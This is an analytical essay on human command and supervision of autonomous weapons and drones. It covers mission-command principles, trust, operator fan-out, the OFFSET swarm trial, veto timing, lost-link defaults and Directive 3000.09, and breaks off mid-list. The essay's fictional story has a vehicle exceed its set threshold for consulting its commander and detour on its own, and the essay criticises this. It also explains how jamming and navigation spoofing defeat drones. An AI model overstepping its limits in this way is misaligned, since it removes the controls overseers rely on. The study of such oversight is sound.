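If an autonomous weapon will be out of contact after launch, a general can centralise decisions about it only beforehand, by reserving the right to approve its search area and targets. There are good reasons for a senior officer to make such a serious decision, but a general at a distant headquarters may not know local details, such as that a market opens in the middle of the search area on Thursdays.

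### Six principles and two assessments

Mission command seems well suited to machines because armies developed it for subordinates whom commanders could not easily reach. According to the Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, a U.S. Army research centre has been trying to fit robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" so that soldiers need not spend most of their attention operating them. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020) calls the Army's seven principles of mission command a wise approach to lethal autonomous weapons because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker.

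Bunker (2020) was less sure in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. AUSA, the US Army association that published the paper, quotes him as saying that mission command deals only with people because no military theorist had imagined armed robots. He wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", and called for a full review of how the doctrine would apply to them.

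In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues presented their own ratings alongside Bunker's. They chose the six principles that appear most often in the doctrine of NATO and five English-speaking countries, and left out competence, the seventh US principle, on which Bunker had rated machines "yes".

| Principle | Can it apply to a machine? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
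| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues base the new ratings largely on a fictional story. In it, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander decides to send the casualty to hospital in a crewless ground vehicle and explains the mission's purpose to it in ordinary speech. The vehicle offers three routes, one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the second, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

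On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery alive.

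**Mutual trust.** According to both assessments, a commander and a machine can't have mutual trust, because a machine can't trust anyone. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence in the vehicle is enough for its task, and they are probably right. A lieutenant needs to trust the captain in order to report bad news or take a risk, but a machine will do either if it is designed to. People may, however, trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm, and the soldiers might easily conclude that it likes him.

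**Shared understanding.** Bunker doubted that people and machines could share an understanding of moral situations as well as technical ones. Hepworth and colleagues answer that the vehicle needs only a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits. But in the same chapter they write that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that machine understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". That is hard to reconcile with a claim that the vehicle can share an understanding with people. The vehicle's readback does not settle whether it has understood an order either. An officer who has misunderstood an order will often reveal it when rephrasing it, but software may produce a fluent paraphrase while the part of the system that chooses the route works from something else.

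Australian doctrine holds that mission command is impossible without commander's intent. Bunker expected the confusion of battle to limit how well a machine could follow an intent. Hepworth and colleagues treat intent as a set of objectives and constraints to guide the machine's choices, but acknowledge that a real mission would need a version the machine could process. One candidate is JSwarm, a language for directing robot swarms. Its structure comes from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language.

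A commander gives an intent to cover what the orders failed to foresee, but a formal version of that intent can contain only what somebody thought to put in. The intent in the story is to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. These goals conflict as soon as the tree appears, and nobody has said how many minutes of delay a given amount of cover is worth. A designer would have to set that rate beforehand or leave the software to infer it, whereas a medic on board would judge by looking at the casualty.

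A mission order says what to achieve but not how. Machines can follow simple ones, as a car's navigation system does when it receives a destination and picks the roads. Broader orders include unstated tasks. A platoon leader ordered to secure a bridge, for example, will assume that the platoon must also keep it intact.

Australian doctrine requires subordinates to show disciplined initiative, which means acting on their own toward the desired end. Hepworth and colleagues count the vehicle's detour as an example because nobody had programmed it for that particular tree. But the vehicle also went past the 5 percent threshold at which it was supposed to consult its commander, which fits poorly with a rating of "within functional bounds".

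**Risk acceptance.** According to both assessments, a machine can accept risk because it can estimate risks and choose between them. But accepting a risk involves more than calculation. In the story, the vehicle estimates the risk, the commander accepts it, and an unconscious soldier bears it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides applying different standards. Bunker seems to ask whether a machine has what a good human subordinate has. Hepworth and colleagues, who want command to replace control as the standard for human authority over autonomous systems, ask whether it can do the same job within limits. Both could be right about the same machine. Hepworth and colleagues also cite recent advances in artificial intelligence, and it is reasonable to revise a 2020 judgment in light of them, but they report no trial of a real vehicle. Their ratings describe what a well-designed machine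 might do in a story whose details, including the tree, the radio and the ending, they chose.

### Staying within bounds and grasping the purpose

The fallen tree case involves two different abilities that are both called "initiative." The first is staying within stated limits, which requires a machine to compare its actions with those limits and to stop or ask before exceeding them. The second is understanding the purpose of an order well enough to notice that the order no longer serves it, and to work out what would. A machine with only the first ability would have waited at the tree for an answer.

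Following an order's wording is easy to confuse with acting on its purpose, because both lead to the same behaviour in situations the commander foresaw. Suppose the wording conflicts with the purpose in 2 percent of missions. A trial of 200 ordinary missions would include only about four such cases, and perfect performance in the other 196 would not show whether the machine grasped the purpose.

Testers would therefore have to construct the conflicts, and people who did not design the machine should write them, since designers tend to prepare for the surprises they can imagine. Some cases should have a hill block the radio and the detour save the casualty. Others should have the enemy jam the radio ahead of an ambush, so that the right choice is to turn back. If every case rewarded the detour, a machine that ignored its limits whenever it lost contact would get full marks.

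Captain Takashima does well on both counts. He sees that his objective has become pointless, and he calls his battalion commander before he tries to turn the battalion round.

Misreading the commander's purpose is far more serious for an armed machine than for an unarmed vehicle, which may lose time or its passenger by taking an unauthorised detour. A weapon that leaves its search area, or adds a new type of target, because this seems to serve the commander's intent removes the limits that were meant to keep wrongful attacks rare. The same error that made the target look legitimate may also lead the weapon to exceed those limits.

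Commanders can use a machine's interpretation of their intent without depending on it by letting it restrict the machine's actions but never expand them. A weapon could hold fire or turn back when an attack no longer seemed to serve the commander's purpose, but it could not enlarge its own area or target list. If it misread the intent, the usual result would be a missed attack. The rule works poorly for an ambulance, where doing nothing may kill the patient, and for a ship's missile defences, where holding fire may lose the ship. Failing to act does much less harm in the case of a drone hunting vehicles on land.

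### Trust and control

A commander who gives a machine any latitude is trusting it to some extent. McFarland observes in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that engineers try to make systems trustworthy, accepting that some of their behaviour will remain uncertain. Lawyers and diplomats instead want people to keep control, and they almost never discuss relying on trust.

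McFarland models trust as something like a contract. A person trusts a machine to do a particular thing in particular circumstances, such as classify an object as military or civilian, and the trust is warranted if the machine can do it. This is more useful than asking whether soldiers trust drones in general, because a commander may have good reason to trust a drone to navigate across a desert but none to trust it to tell a soldier from a farmer.

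He then takes two views of trust and control from research on how organisations manage people:

- If they are *substitutes*, a manager who trusts less has to control more, and one who trusts more can relax.
- If they are *complements*, each supports the other, or both help to manage the relationship at the same time.

A new drone could fit both descriptions. On its first flights, the commander limits how far it can go by giving it a small fuel load, instead of relying on trust. These flights let the commander find out whether trust is warranted, and if the drone performs well within the limit, the commander has a reason to trust it with more.

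McFarland suggests that the law should set limits and interfere no more than necessary in how a system meets them. Designers should then make sure that operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. This works well for a limit such as fuel, which holds whatever the software does. But a limit on target type depends on the weapon recognizing targets correctly, so the commander has to trust the machine to rely on that limit.

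There is little evidence about how much soldiers trust such systems. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), a report from King's College London, described trust among armed forces as underdeveloped and the research on it as thin. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft", but those who had worked with drones more often were more willing to use them.

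Michael takes this as a sign that experience may resolve some of the distrust, but troops who already liked drones may also have asked for them more often. American drones of that period generally had a pilot on the ground, so much of the distrust concerned a remote human pilot. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about attitudes to machines that choose targets themselves. Greater trust is also not a good aim in itself, since some of the distrust may be justified.

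### Pfaff's case for fit

Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armies deciding whether to trust a model rely too heavily on whether it gives accurate and repeatable results under the conditions it was built for. He accepts this test for software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer later and retrain the model if it was wrong. He rejects it for software that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

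Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between a *puzzle*, which has a right answer that more data brings closer, and a *mystery*, which has no right answer. The location of a tank battalion is a puzzle, and Pfaff counts the enemy's intentions and future moves as mysteries. That goes a little far, because captured documents sometimes show what an enemy commander intended, though rarely in time to help anyone decide.

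Like John Zerilli and colleagues, whom he cites, Pfaff also worries about automation bias, and about people losing the skills they would need if a reliable machine failed. So he would judge the people, software, data and procedures together, by how well the whole arrangement suits the place where it has to work. He divides this fit into three parts:

- *Representational fit* is whether the arrangement picks up what matters and presents it clearly, without overloading anyone.
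- *Inferential fit* is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and help someone to act.
- *Adaptive fit* is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the results then change how people and machines see the situation.

Lieutenant Colonel Hewson's battalion shows why it is useful to distinguish reliability from fit. An engineer who tested the system that tracks his platoons would find it reliable, with every symbol in the right place. But the battalion fails all three tests of fit, because Hewson misreads the ground from his map, orders a platoon into the thorns and hears nothing from Connors that would change his mind.

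Pfaff wants commanders to repeat the assessment in every decision cycle, because an arrangement that suited the situation last week may no longer fit. If it doesn't, they should be ready to question the goal as well as the method. This is close to what Takashima does in the clearing. An army that uses machines only to carry out its existing plan faster loses this kind of reassessment.

Fit is too vague, though, to serve as a rule for deciding whether to launch a weapon. Pfaff gives no scores and no threshold below which a commander should refuse to use a system. Adaptive fit also depends on feedback, so a weapon that is out of contact can show it only between missions. Fit still requires reliability, because nobody can draw sound conclusions from a sensor that reports power lines as helicopters.

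Pfaff compares this trust to the trust people place in their own senses, and notes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard is fair for a staff guessing at the enemy's next move, because it can correct a wrong guess in the next cycle, but it is wrong for a weapon that picks its own targets. If one in every hundred vehicles the weapon attacked was a family car, its side might still win the battle, but a commander would have to treat that error rate as a reason not to use the weapon.

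## Supervising execution and the number of systems one person can watch

A commander who has good reason to trust a machine must still check whether it is doing its job. Supervision means making sure that subordinates are carrying out their orders, comparing their progress with the plan, and noticing what needs attention.

### Supervising people and machines

The U.S. Marine Corps prefers to lead by persuasion, partly because it requires less supervision. Marines who believe in a goal will work toward it when nobody is watching, while people who only obey orders tend to need a superior nearby. Commanders still go to see for themselves. In VERBAL IMAGE, the commander of the whole Marine force spends most of a day away from his command post, including several hours at a river crossing. When he returns, the screen shows a cluster of encircled enemy units, but he knows that many of them can no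 longer fight.

A machine's supervisor depends on measurements, and a measurement of progress can mislead. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot that approaches its target quickly while driving into a dead end. A supervisor who checked only the remaining distance would think the robot was doing well until it had to turn back.

### Three to seven subordinates

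The Marine Corps's rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command at least three subordinates and as many as seven. More subordinates give a commander more ways to combine them. But beyond some number, the commander stops considering each one separately and treats them as "a single, inflexible mass".

A commander can supervise fewer subordinates when the situation changes quickly, or under detailed command, which requires following each subordinate's work closely. Suppose a captain can spare 30 minutes of every hour for supervision. If detailed direction takes 10 minutes per platoon, the captain can manage three platoons. If the lieutenants work out the details themselves and need only 5 minutes each, the captain can manage six.

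The Marine rifle squad ran into this limit in the Second World War. At the start of the war, a leader commanded eight Marines in an undivided squad and often could not control them all in combat. The Marine Corps then introduced the fire team of four. The squad grew to thirteen, but its leader now dealt mainly with three team leaders. Adding a layer of command in this way slows both orders and reports.

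An armed force could organise its drones in the same way. If one officer directed seven operators and each operator supervised seven drones, the officer would command 49 drones without anyone exceeding the rule of thumb. But the rule comes from experience with people, and a drone may need much more or much less attention than a lieutenant.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots have a corresponding measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, built it from two quantities. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then

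fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N*/*I* + 1

Suppose a drone can run for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of attention. The operator spends a minute on the first drone and has 9 minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough time to attend to nine more drones. The fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), published a variant that divides a robot's activity time, meaning how long it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. If the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, the result is the same as before. If the drone in the example stands still during the minute of interaction, it is active for only 9 minutes and the fan-out is 9. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), used neglect tolerance to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator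 to manage others.

Both versions assume that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time *W* that a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

If each drone in the example also waits 2 minutes, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4. The table shows the effect of improving one part of the system at a time.

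| | Unattended | Interaction | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 9 min | 1 min | 0 | 10 |
| With waiting | 9 min | 1 min | 2 min | 4 |
| Faster interaction | 9 min | 0.5 min | 2 min | 4.6 |
| Less waiting | 9 min | 1 min | 0.5 min | 7 |
| More autonomy | 18 min | 1 min | 2 min | 7 |

Halving the interaction time hardly helps, because most of the delay comes before the interaction starts. A better control panel may therefore help less than a better way of showing the operator which drone is in trouble.

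Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction, and the limit is rough. The formula counts a drone's waiting time as interaction time even when the operator is busy with another drone. Counting it this way makes more sense when the drone waits because nobody has noticed that it needs help.

They also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Ten drones that each need one minute in every ten would keep an operator busy 100 percent of the time. Staying at or below 70 percent would limit the operator to seven drones, which is also the top of the Marine Corps's range.

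### Simultaneous alarms

Fan-out works with averages, but drones don't take turns to get into trouble. If each of ten drones needs attention for one minute in ten, at random moments, the chance that at least two need it at any given time is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 26%

In war, the moments when drones need their operator's attention will often coincide. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, all ten of an operator's drones may raise an alarm together. If the operator spends one minute on each, the last drone waits 9 minutes, and at 50 kilometres per hour it flies 7.5 kilometres in that time.

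The order in which the operator answers requests also matters. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) deals with robots that recognise their own problems and ask for help. A large team can easily overwhelm the operator. Earlier researchers had tried answering requests in order of arrival or taking the shortest job first. If three requests arrive almost together and need 5, 1 and 1 minutes, answering them in that order makes the robots wait 0, 5 and 6 minutes, a total of 11. Taking the two short jobs first makes them wait 0, 1 and 2 minutes, a total of 3. Shortest-first is a sensible rule for warehouse robots, but with drones the longest job may be the most urgent, for example if that drone is heading for a hospital. In the 2018 paper, the robots instead learn when to interrupt the operator and when to leave the queue alone. Using this method with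 a weapon would mean trusting it to judge how serious its own problem is.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to intervene while a single robot in a laboratory practised tasks involving objects such as a test tube or a brush. From this it calculated that ten such robots would occupy one person for 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one person could look after more than 30 robots on the hardest task and more than 100 on the easiest. But the study did not run ten robots at once, and the paper warns that its averages do not show how many alerts could coincide or how long waits could last. It proposes pausing any robot that needs help while the others continue. That is reasonable in a laboratory but not for aeroplanes, which cannot stop in flight without crashing.

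### Switching between systems

An operator who turns from one drone to another has to remember where the second one was going and why. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

1. reviewing all the robots and choosing the one that needs attention;
2. recalling that robot's goal and situation;
3. working out what it should do;
4. giving the command.

The first part takes longer when there are more robots to review, and the second takes longer when their situations differ. The interaction time in the formula therefore depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate.

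Suppose the interaction in the drone example takes 1 minute plus an extra 6 seconds (0.1 minutes) for every drone under supervision. If *F* is the fan-out, then

*F* = 9 / (1 + 0.1*F*) + 1

The solution is about 6.5, so the operator can manage six drones instead of ten. The six-second figure is invented, but even a little extra time adds up because the operator spends it at every interaction.

Switching can also make the operator lose *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has lost it may not know that another system needs attention.

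### Experiments with simulated vehicles

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out in competitions where eight people raced to find ten targets by guiding up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. The fastest won money, because paid volunteers in earlier tests had made little effort. Olsen and Wood used three types of robot and measured fan-out as the average number active at once.

| Robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
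|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around what it can see | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The most capable robot did far better in the emptier maze, so fan-out depends on the terrain as well as the machine. A manufacturer's figure from an open test range may be of little use in a town. The display also affected fan-out. When the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll, the planning robot's fan-out in the denser maze dropped from 5.11 to 3.97.

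Trust also affected the results. Olsen and Wood had first measured how long each robot could run by itself, but people intervened sooner than these measurements predicted, either because they saw a dead end ahead or because they doubted that the robot could get around a small obstacle. People would probably watch real robots even more closely, since the simulated ones never crashed. Olsen and Wood conclude that their equation captures many but not all of the effects.

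Other results are lower. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of urban search and rescue, gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By Olsen and Goodrich's definition, each robot took up about 43 percent of a person's time if it could plan and about 60 percent if it could not.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is closer to a military task. Twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. There were four displays with different amounts of automation, and three people used each one.

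Aircraft waited for three reasons. On average, they waited 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution, 35 seconds while queued behind another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or failed to redirect one that then flew into a threat area.

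One display warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but operators became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that they neglected the aircraft's immediate needs. The most automated display armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even with this display, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent when waiting times were included, and the largest reduction among the four displays was 67 percent.

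Only three people tested each display, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell advise caution about generalising from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time. The large share of unnoticed problems is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in both sessions and did not differ significantly between displays. It suggests that an operator supervising as few as four aircraft may fail to notice that one is in trouble.

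### The OFFSET swarm trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried far larger numbers in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which held its final field exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the results of one of the two teams and concludes that one person can. On the main days, one person at a time commanded between 81 and 93 real drones and ground vehicles, along with 30 to 125 simulated ones.

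The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than steering the vehicles. Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes, and drones could swap places when batteries ran low. A prewritten mission plan triggered many of the tactics. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

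The display grouped vehicles by the tactic they were carrying out. One published image shows six groups starting a mission, and another lists five tactics in progress. If those images are typical, the commander was supervising about as many units as the Marine Corps recommends, and the software was doing the work of the fire-team leaders.

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Their software produced an estimate every five seconds and classified 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Adams says the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time.

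The estimate has a serious gap because the researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task for the visual part of the workload. Watching was a large part of the job, and a constant average would hide the moments when there was too much to look at.

The trial also had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and revived drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. The enemies, civilians and bombs were printed markers that the drones' cameras could easily read. Adams and colleagues have good evidence that an expert with a support crew can launch and redirect about a hundred vehicles. But their commanders did not have to check whether a drone had mistaken a farmer for a soldier, which is the kind of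 supervision an armed swarm would need most.

### Long watches

A supervisor can also have too little to do. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, declines over a long watch. When nothing happens for hours, attention drifts and the watcher comes to expect that nothing will. Cummings and Mitchell name boredom and complacency, as well as overload, as causes of lost situation awareness.

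Even a modest decline in detection can matter. If a watcher notices 95 percent of faults at the start of a shift and 80 percent three hours later, the share missed quadruples from 5 to 20 percent.

Greater autonomy makes the problem worse because it leaves the operator with less to do. Suppose a crewless submarine can run for 8 hours and then needs 5 minutes of attention. Its fan-out is 480/5 + 1 = 97. An operator with one such submarine would be idle 99 percent of the time, and an operator with 97 would never get a break. The best number is somewhere in between, but the formula can't be used to find it because it doesn't distinguish between a bored operator and an alert one.

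Alarms help with the faults that designers foresaw, but they may also encourage automation bias, so that people overlook an event when no alarm sounds. Supervisors can take turns, though the person taking over then has to learn what each machine is doing. Inserting occasional fake faults gives supervisors something to find and shows how many they miss.

The OFFSET commanders took turns in shifts of one to three and a half hours. They rated their fatigue at about 52 on a 100-point scale during two morning shifts of three hours or more. Their rating was almost as high, at about 50, during a one-hour shift at 6 p.m., the fifth shift of that day. Shorter shifts may therefore not be enough if people are tired from the rest of the day. These ratings don't measure how much the commanders missed.

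### Watching each machine or the whole group

Someone who supervises a hundred drones can't follow each of them, so they have to watch what the group achieves, such as how much of a town it has searched. That is often the right thing to watch, because a commander who wants to know whether the enemy has left a district doesn't need to know which drone searched which street.

But group measures can hide individual errors. If one drone out of a hundred strays 3 kilometres from its assigned position, the average position of the group moves by only 30 metres. A display that shows 99 percent of the drones inside their search area looks reassuring, even if the other one is over a school. A drone that stays in its area and on schedule may also attack a bus there, while the figures for the group hardly change.

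Supervisors who watch each machine separately can miss what the machines do together. Ten crewless boats might each keep the required distance from a fishing boat and still surround it, leaving it no way out. Ten operators, each watching one boat, could all report that everything was in order.

A commander therefore needs to see both the group's effect, to judge how the battle is going, and the individual machines, to supervise what each weapon attacks.

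One compromise is for the operator to monitor the group as a whole and look at an individual drone only when it is about to attack. The number of drones one person can supervise then depends on how many attacks need review. Suppose each armed drone finds a possible target every 20 minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to examine it. Forty drones would produce two possible targets a minute and take up all of the operator's time. Capping the operator's workload at 70 percent would reduce the number to 28. Where real targets are rare, most reviews would be of false alerts, and an operator who has rejected twenty in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

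These figures also assume that the possible targets arrive at an even pace. If the drones reach an enemy column together and ten of them find targets within a minute, the operator needs 5 minutes to examine them all. A system that attacks unless someone objects within 30 seconds would attack most of those targets before the operator had examined them.

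## Stopping, redirecting and recalling a system that goes wrong

An operator who sees that a drone is about to attack the wrong vehicle has to stop it before it hits, and the order may arrive too late even if the drone can receive orders.

### The steps of a correction

A correction has six steps:

1. notice the deviation;
2. judge whether it is real and how much it matters;
3. choose a remedy;
4. transmit the order;
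5. have the machine carry it out;
6. confirm the effect.

Suppose a crewless patrol boat leaves its assigned area. Its operator sees the boat's symbol cross the boundary on the screen, considers whether the boat has really left or is only misreporting its position, and orders it back. After the boat turns, the operator checks its position by radar, because a boat with faulty navigation could report that it had returned when it had not.

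The third step offers five main remedies:

- *Changing the task* sends the machine to do something else, such as search another valley. It suits a machine that works properly but has an outdated mission.
- *Narrowing the limits* lets the mission continue in a smaller area or against fewer types of target.
- *Aborting an engagement* breaks off one attack. The weapon can still start another.
- *Recalling the system* ends the mission. The machine needs enough fuel, working navigation and somewhere to land, and many munitions can't come back at all.
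- *Withdrawing it from service* takes every copy out of use, including those that have caused no trouble.

If a drone has mistaken a delivery van for a missile launcher, aborting the attack does not protect other vans of the same model. Because a drone can usually attack later, the operator should still abort first and then narrow its limits or recall it.

### Whether a veto can arrive in time

All the steps up to the fifth must finish before the harm is irreversible. If *T* is the time from target selection to impact, a veto works only if

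reporting + noticing + judging + sending + aborting < *T*

The table gives an invented example in which judging includes the choice of remedy.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon reports its target | 2 | 2 |
| The operator notices the report | 10 | 12 |
| The operator judges it to be wrong | 8 | 20 |
| The abort order reaches the weapon | 2 | 22 |
| The weapon breaks off | 1 | 23 |

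The veto comes 8 seconds too late if impact follows selection by 15 seconds, but works with 2 seconds to spare if impact follows by 25. To gain the extra 10 seconds, a weapon flying at 50 metres per second would have to select its target from 1,250 metres away instead of 750, and its picture of the target is worse at the longer distance. It could instead circle for 10 seconds, but a lorry at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 170 metres in that time and may reach the cover of trees.

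The operator accounts for 18 of the 23 seconds. Halving both transmission times would save only 2 seconds, so a faster radio would not be enough in the 15-second case. The operator would have to notice and judge the problem in under 10 seconds.

Confirmation takes longer still. If the weapon's report that it has broken off takes another 2 seconds, it arrives at 25 seconds, when a weapon that failed to break off would be hitting its target, so the operator has no time for a second attempt.

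The 23 seconds is also only an average, and some cases will take longer. If the total follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, it exceeds 25 seconds about 31% of the time. Designers would have to allow about 30 seconds to keep late vetoes down to 5%.

With some weapons, people cannot realistically intervene in time. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a bomb dispenser that releases 40 "skeets" over a group of armoured vehicles. Each skeet finds its own target within seconds. Work calculates that it would take 40 operators to give humans a veto over every skeet. He concludes that a general requirement for real-time supervision is neither realistic nor desirable, and that it might push commanders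 toward unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians.

The example shows that nobody can demand a veto over every munition, but it is less useful as a guide to weapons that search widely. The last chance to correct the skeets comes when the dispenser releases them over a group that a person has chosen, covering at most about 15 acres. Work also describes LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, an area more than 2,600 times as large. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. A data link could have let operators intervene, but CNAS notes that it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

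### A link that works part of the time

If the link is up 80% of the time, an operator can correct the system remotely at most 80% of the time. The figure may be lower because the link has to work twice, once for the report and once for the order. If outages are so short that the two moments are independent, both messages get through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If outages last for minutes, the figure is close to 80%.

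Delay further reduces the chance that a veto succeeds. With the variable reaction times above, a veto meets a 25-second deadline about 69% of the time. Even if the link works for both messages 80% of the time, and outages are independent of the operator's reaction time, the veto succeeds in 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 55% of cases.

These figures apply to a weapon that attacks unless someone objects. Designers could instead make it wait for permission, so that a lost message or a slow operator would prevent the attack. The commander would then lose some lawful attacks, including the one-fifth or more that fall during outages. That loss is usually acceptable for a drone that hunts vehicles, but not for a gun that has to stop an incoming missile.

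An average of 80% can also mislead because outages are not spread evenly. A link that works all the way to the front but fails over the enemy's position may have a good average and still be useless for stopping an attack.

### What the weapon does when it loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do without a link. The table lists four common defaults and how each can fail.

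| Default | Purpose | How it can fail under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Save the machine and end the mission | False navigation signals lead it to the wrong place, or it leads the enemy to its launch site |
| Loiter | Wait for the link to come back | The jammer stays on until the fuel runs out, while the machine is easy to shoot down |
| Continue | Complete the mission | It attacks on old information and nobody can call it off |
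| Disarm | Prevent an attack without supervision | Anyone with a jammer gains protection, and the machine may land intact in enemy hands |

An enemy with a jammer can choose when the default takes effect. An enemy who learns that a type of drone turns back after losing its link can keep it away from a bridge without firing a shot. The drone may be unable to tell jamming from a hill blocking the signal, although returning might be right in one case and waiting in the other.

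Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 may be an example of a failed return to base. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

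The war in Ukraine has produced firmer evidence of how often links and navigation fail. Watling and Reynolds, two analysts at the British institute RUSI, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. Letting a drone continue its mission has failed there as well. In late 2024, dozens of Russia's Shahed attack drones strayed into Belarus, a Russian ally, probably because Ukraine had sent them false navigation signals. A Shahed ordinarily flies to coordinates set before launch, so if false signals mislead it about its position, it keeps flying toward the wrong place.

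Armies on both sides have responded to jamming in two ways, with opposite effects on control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The operator keeps the video feed and can still call off the attack, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Other drones carry software that takes over the final approach once the operator has marked a target. These drones can continue their approach despite jamming, but the operator can't call off the attack in the last seconds, when the picture is clearest and a mistake would be easiest to see.

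Designers can combine defaults for lost contact. A drone might disarm immediately, circle for two minutes in case a hill is blocking the signal, and then fly home without satellite navigation. That sequence protects civilians well, but the enemy can still easily defeat the mission by cutting the link. Commanders have to decide beforehand which failure they would rather accept, as they do when they set limits on area and time.

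### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on overriding weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the January 2023 text appears to be still in force.

The directive has four requirements that bear directly on correction:

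- A weapon that can't finish its attacks as intended must still break off or ask the operator, but the limits now cover area and other conditions as well as time.
- The controls must show the system's status clearly and give trained operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed.
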